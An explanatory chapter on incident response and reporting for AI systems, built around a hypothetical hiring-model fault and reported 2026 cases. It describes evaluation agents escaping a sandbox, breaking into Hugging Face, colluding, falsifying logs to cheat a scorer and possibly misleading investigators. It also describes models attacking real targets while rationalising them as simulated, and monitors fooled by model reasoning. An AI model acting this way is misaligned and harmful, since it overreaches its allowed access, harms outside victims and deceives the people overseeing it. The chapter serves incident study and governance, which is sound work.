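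The company can reduce the number of alarms by requiring a second signal before it interrupts anyone, or by sending minor alarms in a weekly report. Both delay the response to a real fault, so urgent alarms should be reserved for events that could cause serious harm within a day, such as a summary that contains another applicant's address. Users may also ignore requests for feedback. A participant in the CAISI workshops expected people to answer pop-up surveys only if they were unhappy.

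### Changes the supplier does not announce

A deployer may not be able to see when its supplier changes something. The three changes to Claude Code in 2026 did not change any model's name, and they did not affect customers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API. The effect of a fault can also depend on who sells the service. The routing error of 2025 never affected more than 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's platform, and on Google's it affected less than 0.0004 per cent.

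The contract can require notice of changes, but a supplier cannot give notice of a bug it has not found. The hiring company's own defence is the set of 50 applications that it scores every week. Because the applications stay the same, a change in their scores must come from the system and not from the applicants. The check is also quite sensitive. If a score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two weekly averages has this standard error:

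2 × √(2 ÷ 50) = 0.4 points

A 1-point shift in the average would therefore stand out. In the live queue, the company could not tell whether such a shift came from the vendor or from a different mix of applicants.

The check is much weaker against a fault that affects only some requests. If 0.8 per cent go to the wrong server, the chance that any of the 50 applications will be among them is only about one in three, and a single odd score would look like ordinary variation. At Anthropic, follow-up requests tended to return to the same server as the first, so 50 requests in one session might all miss the fault. The company would do better to score the applications a few at a time, in separate sessions at different hours throughout the week, and to record the time of each.

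## Incident response: from first signal to recovery

Monitoring can show that something may be wrong with the hiring company's system. Someone then has to decide how serious it is, limit the damage and fix the problem. Incident response covers this work, from the first signal until the company has checked that the repair holds.

### Incidents, near misses and ordinary errors

| Category | Meaning | At the hiring company |
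|---|---|---|
| Incident | An event in which the system caused harm or broke a stated limit | A faulty version rejects strong candidates for three months |
| Near miss | An event that could have done either but did not | An engineer finds the fault the evening before release |
| Vulnerability | A weakness that could lead to an incident | Red-teamers show that hidden text can raise a score |
| Ordinary error | A wrong result of a kind, and at a rate, that the company accepted in advance | Version 3 rejects one applicant whom a recruiter would have interviewed |

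Whether an event counts as an incident or a near miss can depend on the company's written rules. Suppose version 3 falsely writes in a summary that an applicant once lost a job for theft, but the recruiter checks the résumé and ignores the remark, so the applicant comes to no harm. If the company has a written rule against false accusations in summaries, this is an incident because the system broke a stated limit; otherwise, it is a near miss. A company that writes down few limits will therefore record few incidents, however unsafe its system is. It makes sense to investigate both kinds of event in the same way, since only the recruiter's care prevented harm. Aviation and healthcare collect reports of near misses as well as accidents.

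Ordinary errors are harmful too. In the month of the bias test, version 3 rejected 116 suitable applicants, each of whom lost the chance of an interview. The company cannot open 116 investigations a month, so it can treat such rejections as ordinary as long as they seem unconnected and stay within the error rate it approved. If they share a cause or exceed that rate, they are an incident, even if no single rejection looks unusual. The applicants never agreed to the rate, so each of them still needs a way to challenge the decision.

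### From the alarm back to version 1

Once a quarter, the company compares a month's scores with the baseline it recorded for version 1. This time the stability index passes the alarm level because scores have fallen. Recruiters read some of the low-scoring applications and find strong candidates among them. Staff also check the scores of the 50 applications they score every week. Those scores dropped in the week version 2 replaced version 1, which suggests the new version is the cause. Staff had seen the drop at the time but assumed the new version was simply stricter.

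Most steps of the response depend on records that the company made before it knew of any fault.

| Step | What the company does | Record it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Notices that scores have fallen | Baseline scores and the weekly check |
| Judge severity | Counts the applicants who may be affected | Output log |
| Take charge | Puts one person in command | Response plan |
| Contain | Returns to version 1 | Stored copy of version 1 with its settings and test results |
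| Preserve evidence | Copies the logs, models and data | Manifest of hashes |
| Find causes | Compares what went into each version | Lineage graph |
| Repair | Corrects the labels, retrains and scores people again | Personnel database and original applications |
| Tell those affected | Writes to applicants | Log linking scores to applicants |
| Check the repair | Repeats the tests | Evaluation protocol, bias and red-team reports |

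To judge severity, staff ask how many people the fault affects, how badly it affects them, whether the company can undo the damage, and whether the fault is still active. Versions 2 and 3 have scored 6,000 applications and rejected 4,700, and the system scores about 67 more every day. The company can still interview people it wrongly rejected, but it has already filled some of the jobs.

Agents raise further questions about severity because they can act in ways nobody asked for. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, rates agent incidents on two scales. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond the user's intended limits, and deceptiveness is what it did to avoid detection or hide evidence. Neither scale measures the damage, which a responder has to judge separately.

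The person in charge needs the authority to stop the system without asking permission. At the hiring company, this person first holds back all rejection letters. A pause is worthwhile when:

(chance that the fault is real) × (harm the pause would prevent) > cost of the pause

When applicants already wait days for an answer, another day does little harm, so a weak suspicion is enough to justify pausing the system. Pausing one that dispatches ambulances could lead to deaths, so its owners would need stronger evidence or a manual system ready to take over.

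The company then has to choose how to contain the fault. Switching the system off works even if nobody knows the cause, but recruiters would have to read 2,000 applications a month, which takes 167 hours at five minutes each. Removing a tool, such as the ability to look up applicants' websites, limits what a system can do while it stays in use, but it would not help here because the scores themselves are wrong. Returning to an earlier version, called a rollback, works if that version lacks the fault, and the weekly scores suggest that version 1 is free of it.

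A rollback has to restore the whole system, including version 1's prompt, threshold and résumé converter. If the vendor hosts the model, it must still offer the model that version 1 used. Version 1 also lacks every repair engineers have made since, including any resistance to hidden text they trained into version 3. Staff therefore add a separate check for hidden text and run version 1 on recent test applications before relying on it.

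Before anyone tries to fix the data, staff copy the logs, both faulty versions and all five batches to storage that the project team cannot alter. Correcting the labels in the original file would destroy the best evidence of the fault. The company also pauses its routine deletion of old applications, as far as data-protection law allows, because it will need their full text and its monitoring logs hold that for only a sample.

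### The cause, the repair and the 6,000 applicants

Staff follow the lineage graph to batch 5. Each older batch lists about 600 people who withdrew their applications, but batch 5 lists none because of the faulty export described in the lineage example. To confirm that the wrong labels lowered the scores, engineers correct the labels, train version 4 with the same settings as version 3, and find that the strong candidates now score well.

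The company also has to ask why nobody noticed that a whole category had disappeared. It had no check on new exports, and the staff who replaced the personnel software did not know that a model learned from its records. Many organisations hold a blameless review at this stage. Reviewers look for the conditions that made a mistake likely rather than for someone to punish, since people who fear punishment may not report what they saw. The hiring company now uses a program to compare the label counts in each new batch with those of earlier years.

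While the engineers were working on version 4, staff scored the 6,000 applications again with version 1. It passed 400 of the 4,700 people whom versions 2 and 3 had rejected. Recruiters read all 400 applications in about 33 hours and would have interviewed 150 of the applicants. Version 4 later passed another 90, and recruiters would have interviewed 30 of them. Some of these 180 people probably lost their interviews because of ordinary errors rather than the mislabelled batch. The company cannot tell which, and it has no good reason to treat them differently.

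The company offers the 180 an interview if the job is still open, and otherwise an explanation and a place in the next round. It also tells the other 4,520 rejected applicants about the fault so that they can ask for a review, because the new scores can also be wrong. People who passed only because of the fault keep their interviews. Legal duties to notify authorities are separate.

Version 4 has to pass the full evaluation, bias tests and red-team exercise before it goes live. The company adds a test for this fault, using 100 past candidates who withdrew and whose records it kept out of training. They should score about as well as similar candidates who stayed. The incident remains open until the next quarterly check, in case the scores fall again.

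### Failures that do not repeat on demand

In conventional software, an engineer can often reproduce a failure, find the faulty line of code and change it. Each of these steps is harder with language models.

If version 3 makes the false accusation of theft in 5 per cent of runs on that résumé, there is a 36 per cent chance (0.95²⁰) that 20 reruns will all come out clean. Engineers would need 59 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it again. A few clean reruns are therefore weak evidence that the applicant is mistaken, and the log of the original output may be the only proof of the accusation.

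There may also be no faulty line of code to find. Every program in the hiring company's training pipeline worked as its engineers intended, but the model learned the wrong pattern from bad labels. Engineers cannot simply delete that pattern, so they have to retrain the model, which can change its other behaviour, or put a safeguard around it. Either way, they can only show that the failure has become rarer, so they have to check the repair by comparing failure rates before and after.

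A model is harder to contain when it can act quickly and in many copies at once. Staff have to find every copy, including versions trained from the faulty one, before they can be sure they have switched it off.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face, May to August 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models ran as agents, with reduced safeguards, in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. Agents left that environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting site. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol took part.

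The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent exchanging unapproved messages, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handle the July outage do not learn what this activity means |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and responders trace it to a cybersecurity evaluation | On-call staff advise that the evaluation need not stop |
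| 4–7 July | Heavy agent activity makes an internal service fail | OpenAI takes the service offline, preserves its storage, revokes credentials, rebuilds it and resumes the evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | OpenAI does not detect this at the time |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face detects the intrusion, removes the intruder and rebuilds the affected machines |
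| 16–17 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected its data |
| 19 July | A security tool at OpenAI raises an alert at 12:03 UTC | Responders begin to stop the evaluation at 17:37 |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | OpenAI informs Hugging Face, blocks the evaluation and discloses its role |

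By the definition above, OpenAI already had an incident in May, because agents had broken a stated limit, even though nobody outside the company had yet been harmed. People noticed both this activity and the June alert, but they misjudged the severity and did not share information well between teams. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI accepts that some early signs should have led to an earlier response.

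The July repair also failed quickly. Responders closed the weakness they had found, but evaluations resumed on 7 July and agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC. As in the red-team retest, blocking known routes did not stop a system searching for others. Responders did not yet understand that the agents were working together, so they treated the outage as a security fault in one service.

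Even on 19 July, five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop the evaluation. In that time agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. They read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI then had trouble finding every copy of the research model. Staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work involving that family of models, but they found another little-used version and shut it down on 29 July.

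Hugging Face discovered the intrusion through its own monitoring, in which a language model helps sort security alerts. Its staff then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days. The first models they tried refused because the providers' safeguards could not distinguish a defender submitting attack records from an attacker. Staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on their own machines, which also kept stolen credentials in-house. Hugging Face advises others to have such a model vetted and ready before an incident.

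The 16 July disclosure recommended that users replace their access tokens and review recent account activity, so they could protect themselves before anyone had identified the attacker. OpenAI's confirmation came about ten days after the intrusion, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*.

### What the outside investigators could see

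OpenAI let two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine the agents' behaviour. They published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) on the same day as OpenAI's report. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could cheat it.

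The investigators spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two. OpenAI set the period, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with them. The questions did not cover the earlier activity in training, the break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the company's response or its planned repairs. The investigation therefore cannot show whether OpenAI handled the warnings well, and outsiders have only the company's own account of that.

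OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the text. The investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They took no payment. They could not run the main model, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too, so they could not test how the agents would have behaved in slightly different circumstances.

Most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and about 7 per cent contained entries that agents had falsified. The falsified entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. Wijk and colleagues published before seeing OpenAI's report, so they could not address the apparent conflict. Either way, an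 investigator needs a log that the system under investigation cannot write to.

Nobody could have read all this material in six days, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse it, using about $400,000 of computing credits. It produced well over a thousand pages. The investigators found errors in this work and expect more remain. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. A different model would have been a better choice for at least part of the analysis, though it might have made similar mistakes.

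According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in more depth, including how training produced the behaviour. Ideally, independent researchers would do this work or at least review it.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI already had a response plan for AI safety incidents. It is adding rules on which kinds of model behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve its restart. Monitors now read the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever those models use tools in training or evaluation. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

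This rule reverses the decision of 27 June, when the evaluation continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. It will cause some unnecessary pauses, but a pause of a few hours does little harm compared with what happened in July. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if staff do not answer a page.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company improved its monitors knowing about this incident, so they may do less well on the next one. An alert would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and staff had decided not to stop the evaluation after the June alert.

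Some of OpenAI's repairs concern the models themselves. In training, agents had sometimes earned rewards for solutions they reached by tampering with their environment, and this behaviour increased during one of the training runs for the research model. OpenAI is now training models to stop safely or ask for help when a task is broken. It also paused some training of new models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed the release of its next model, Astra, while it re-evaluated its safety practices.

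### Four incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review began on 23 July, and staff stopped all cybersecurity evaluations that day. By the next day they had identified three incidents among 141,006 test runs. On 27 July they notified the affected organisations they could reach, and on 30 July they published an account. Neither of the two organisations reached by then had noticed the intrusion.

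The first search missed some transcripts. Staff found them in August, along with a fourth incident from January, while preparing records for METR. Anthropic disclosed the incident on 9 September, after a wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The models had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional target's computer. Their instructions described the exercise as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration meant the models could reach the internet. The instructions didn't specify which systems were off limits.

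| Model | What happened | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional one | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems | Kept describing its surroundings as simulated and continued |
| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated organisations' systems | Stopped after concluding that they were real |
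| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has studied this case less closely |

In July, Anthropic judged the first three incidents to be closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, in which a model does not behave as its developers intend. The models had received false information and seemed to treat it as true. Anthropic was also somewhat encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped on its own.

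By September, Anthropic had changed its view. Researchers reran the models from points within the original transcripts and altered the evidence they saw. When the researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model kept attacking in most reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness in pursuing a task and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify its actions. It concedes that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had said.

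The later judgement is better supported because it rests on many runs under varied conditions. The company is still responsible for the open connection, and Anthropic itself says the incidents would not have occurred in a properly isolated environment. A response team should label its first account of a cause as provisional, particularly if it comes from the model's own explanation.

Anthropic could not find a single root cause in training. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, against roughly 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the test was a simulation, so the figures may not predict how they would treat a real target. One group of new monitors would have missed the original incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify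 everything as simulated. Other safeguards, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour.

In Anthropic's incidents, unlike OpenAI's, the connection was already open, each model worked alone, and Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence. On METR's scales, both sets would rank high on overreach, but OpenAI's would rank higher on deceptiveness because agents tried to falsify their records to fool the scorer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a separate case from the UK AI Security Institute's tests, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after testers had deliberately given it internet access.

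METR is investigating all four of Anthropic's incidents under an extendable eight-week agreement. The agreement covers transcripts from outside the incident period and lets employees share confidential information. According to Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, METR's researchers received employee-level access to internal systems in October. These terms allow a much broader inquiry than the six days at OpenAI.

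### Plans, drills and the value of speed

A response plan should let a person on duty act without first working out who is allowed to decide. The hiring company's plan might fit on two pages. It would name the person in charge and a deputy, list the signs that require a pause, explain how to restore version 1 and include contacts at the vendor. The company should keep a copy outside the systems that an incident could take down.

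Staff can test the plan in a discussion exercise, where someone describes an invented incident step by step and each person says what they would do. A live drill also tests the equipment. Suppose the company practices a rollback on a copy of the system, and it takes nine hours because nobody kept the old résumé converter. Staff then store the converter with version 1, and the next drill takes one hour.

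At 67 applications a day, those eight hours spare only about 22 people from a faulty score. Calculating the stability index every month instead of every quarter could have spared 4,000. The company lost most of its time in detection, so preparation would help most by making detection faster.

Most of OpenAI's delay came from judging the evidence. Stopping the evaluation in July took hours, but it came 22 days after the June alert and about eight weeks after the activity in May. A drill that rehearsed only the shutdown would not have tested that judgement. A more useful exercise would give the on-call team an ambiguous alert, give another team an observation that makes the alert alarming, and see whether the two teams talk to each other.

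A fast response matters more when the system acts quickly. At Hugging Face, the agents went from running code on one machine to having administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours, over a weekend. Hugging Face has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. The hiring company could leave a drift alarm until Monday, but it would need to respond immediately to an agent sending applicants' files to strangers.

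These cases suggest that preparation helps, but none of the three companies has compared similar incidents with and without it, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Hugging Face's AI analysis saved days even though staff had to switch models partway through, and Anthropic stopped its evaluations on the first day of its review. However, Anthropic's earliest incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months, and OpenAI already had a response plan before the incidents began. The hiring company can at least time its own drills and record how long each real alarm takes to reach someone who can stop the system.

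## Reporting incidents to authorities and the public

The hiring company has told its rejected applicants about the mislabelled batch. It may also have to tell a public authority, and a warning would help other employers that train models on data from the same personnel software.

To let people protect themselves, a warning has to reach them within hours or days and describe what to look for, even if nobody knows the cause yet. Hugging Face, for example, advised users in its notice of 16 July to replace their access tokens. Enforcement can take months and requires names, dates and preserved records that are usable as evidence in court. Researchers who want to learn from incidents need causes and many comparable cases, including near misses, but they can often do without the company's name.

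One incident report is not enough, because the first account of the cause can be wrong. The main reporting laws therefore accept a short first report that the company can correct later. Between July and September, for example, Anthropic changed its account of what caused its incidents, so an authority that had received only the July version would have had the wrong explanation.

### Who must report what, and by when

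The EU's AI Act sets separate reporting duties for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are the most capable models. The Act calls the developer of either a "provider". A voluntary code of practice adds detail to the duty for models. California and New York regulate "frontier developers", who train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

| Rule | Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
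|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Serious incident | Market surveillance authority where it happened | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027, systems in regulated products from 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Serious incident and possible corrective measures | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | Applies since 2 August 2025 |
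| Code of practice, Commitment 9 | Providers that signed | The same, in more detail | The same | First report in 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Voluntary, in use |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | Applies since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | A state office | 72 hours after a reasonable belief that it happened | From 1 January 2027 |

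The Article 73 deadlines come from the Act's 2024 text. The state rules come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026). Both states also require developers to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. A similar Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

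The AI Act defines a "serious incident" as a malfunction or other event that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

A "critical safety incident" in California is any of the following:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
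- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm. The law sets the level at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to bring out this behaviour do not count.

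Only the last of these can apply before anyone is hurt. New York and Illinois use the same definition, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026).

California and New York require reports to include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. This is enough to alert an official but not to explain a failure. Reports don't have to include the details that Arnold and Llerena say an investigator would want after the Hugging Face break-in, such as how secure the test environment was, what the models' instructions rewarded, how long detection took, and whether there had been earlier signs.

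The two laws also do not require the developer to tell the victim. If the break-in had been reportable and the reporting period had started on 20 July, when OpenAI began to find Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, the report would have been due by 23 July in New York and by 4 August in California. Hugging Face had removed the intruder by 13 July, so a report on either date would have come too late to warn the company. Reports to the two states are exempt from public-records requests. California will publish anonymised totals every year from 2027, and New York from 2028.

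### What the omnibus put off

The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, delays the rules for high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The rules now apply to stand-alone systems, including the hiring company's, from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to systems built into regulated products, such as machinery, from 2 August 2028, according to the law firm CMS.

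Article 73 is in a different chapter from the requirements for high-risk systems, but it binds only the providers of such systems, so the sensible reading is that the hiring company has no duty under it before December 2027. The European Commission had expected the duty to apply from August 2026 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Authorities will wait 16 months longer for mandatory reports about systems that sort job applicants or score borrowers. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the omnibus mostly delayed the Act without fixing it.

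The omnibus did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models. They have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone for breaking them until 2 August 2026, as Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* explains.

### The hiring company and a near miss

If the mislabelled batch had come to light in 2028, with Article 73 in force, the company would have had the provider's duty to report because it developed the scoring system itself.

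Nobody died, no infrastructure failed, and a lost interview is unlikely to count as serious harm to property. The company would therefore have to report the incident only if the fault breached an obligation that protects fundamental rights, such as the ban on discrimination in employment. Wrongly rejecting 180 people is not discrimination if the errors fell on everyone alike. But if most of the people who withdrew in batch 5 were women who had found jobs with shorter hours, the model might have learned to mark down features common in women's applications, and the incident could be reportable. The closest published example is discriminatory loan approvals, which A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* mentions as an incident involving fundamental rights.

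The company therefore needs the results of its bias test to decide whether it has a legal duty to report. It might not finish the test within 15 days, but the Act lets a provider file an incomplete report first. Until it tells the authority, the company must also not change the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. Staff could break this rule by rushing to correct the labels in the only copy of batch 5.

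Other laws already apply. If a summary showed one applicant's home address to another applicant, EU data-protection law would generally give the company 72 hours to notify the data-protection authority. The American laws in the table would not apply, because the company does not train frontier models.

Now suppose an engineer finds the wrong labels the evening before version 2 goes live. No applicant has lost anything, so Article 73 does not apply, however serious the consequences would have been. Outsiders hear about the fault only if the company chooses to tell them.

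Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the AI Act never mentions near misses, but the code of practice mentions them three times. Providers that signed the code must consider near misses when they identify risks, and in some cases must reassess their safety framework or update their report on a model. They do not have to report near misses to anyone.

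### Harm during internal testing

OpenAI's agents harmed another company during an internal test, and an internal research model did most of the damage. Whether any law required a report is disputed in both the United States and Europe.

In California, three of the four kinds of incident drop out because nobody was hurt and the damage was nowhere near $1 billion. Arnold and Llerena go through the fourth kind, deception, element by element:

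1. **Did the models deceive their developer?** In July, Arnold and Llerena thought this arguable, because the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. The case is stronger now that outside investigators have found that agents falsified records and evaded automated checks.
2. **Was the test designed to bring out this behaviour?** Probably not. It was meant to measure hacking skill on set tasks, not deception of OpenAI. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation, but the statute's exclusion is narrower than that.
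3. **Did the incident show materially increased catastrophic risk?** Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest element to satisfy, since the incident was so far from mass injury or a billion-dollar loss. On the other side, the law's definition of catastrophic risk specifically covers cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. The agents did both, on a small scale.

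A developer could reasonably conclude that it had no duty to report. Applying the definition also requires information that often comes only from an investigation. Arnold and Llerena object that reporting is supposed to produce this information, so a law should not require a company to have it first.

The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, told KQED in July that the law was still strong. By September, he was calling its failure to cover the hack a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

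In Europe, the argument is about what the AI Act covers. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters, of the think tank cep, argues that this exemption covers the test, and that the reporting duty in Article 55 binds only providers of models already on the market. On this view, OpenAI had no clear duty to report the most consequential AI security incident so far.

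The stronger of two possible replies is that GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. If OpenAI was already offering that model in the EU, it had Article 55 duties for it, and the Commission could ask whether the company had properly assessed the model's risks. Even then, the break-in would still have to meet the definition of a serious incident. The weaker reply is that the exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, and Hugging Face's servers were real. The Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, but OpenAI had planned a closed test.

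### The report about a German wiki

OpenAI did file a serious incident report with the Commission about another case, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it to exchange messages. In September, a Commission spokesperson confirmed the filing but would not say when it had arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The date matters because Article 55 requires providers to report without undue delay.

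Hennis, whose company sells compliance training, doubts that OpenAI was required to file the report, since nobody died, infrastructure kept running, and filling an abandoned wiki with messages is hardly serious harm to property. The Commission has not said which provision OpenAI filed under. The code of practice makes it less risky for providers to report when they are unsure they have to, because it states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

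The code may be working as intended, with companies reporting doubtful cases because doing so has little downside for them. The company may equally have filed because it was under intense scrutiny after the Hugging Face break-in, soon after the Commission gained the power to fine it, and one filing is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### The Commission's questions

The Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic without needing a mandatory incident report. Both had voluntarily provided documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, which cites Euronews. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said in October that such requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models.

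Later questions were more specific. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of both companies could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing their replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption. Lawyers had disputed this in October. If the Commission opens investigations, the cases could settle how far the Act applies inside a laboratory.

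Possible fines are much larger in the EU than in the US. The EU can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of yearly sales, which is $600 million for a company that sells $20 billion a year. California's limit is $1 million per violation. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

### Public collections of incidents

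Because official reports are mostly confidential, the public relies on collections built from other sources. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone. Its editors review them and group reports about the same event under one entry. In the entry on the Hugging Face break-in, the editors inferred the date, 11 July, from Hugging Face's account, and their notes cover developments into September.

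The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor based on news stories. Software sorts events into incidents, where harm happened, and hazards, where it could have, then writes a summary and a reason for the classification. The monitor has at least two entries for this break-in: *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), from July, and *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), from August. Both are classified as incidents, so anyone adding up the entries would count the break-in twice.

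Duplicates are only part of the problem. The number of entries in a year is roughly:

entries = uses of AI × incidents per use × share that gets into the collection × entries per incident

Suppose that in one year AI systems are used 10 million times, one use in 100,000 leads to an incident, and a tenth of the incidents get into the collection, adding 10 entries. The next year there are 20 million uses and one in 200,000 leads to an incident, but journalists are more interested and cover enough cases for three-tenths to get in, adding 30 entries. The number of new entries has tripled, although each use is half as likely to lead to an incident.

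Nobody knows the total number of uses or the share of incidents that go unreported, so the true incident rate cannot be calculated from the reported cases. The missing cases also differ from those in the collection, since the press covers a famous company's escaped agents but not 180 applicants who never learned why they were rejected. Comparing the two collections is also unreliable, because they select and count events differently.

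The collections are still good for finding examples. Before its next red-team exercise, the hiring company could search them for failures of recruitment software and turn each one into a test.

### Mandatory, voluntary and confidential reporting

The argument for mandatory reporting is that companies have little reason to publish their own failures, and those that do attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. The events of 2026 support this. OpenAI disclosed its role in the intrusion only after Hugging Face had detected and publicized it, and Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI's disclosure.

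Laseter warns in UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026) that some reporting rules might discourage voluntary reporting and leave both government and industry less informed. A company that fears being fined for the problems it finds may not look as hard for them. Arnold and Llerena want to reduce this risk by asking for little at first, keeping reports confidential and allowing more time when an incident is not urgent. In exchange, the law would cover many more events, including security failures that have not yet hurt anyone.

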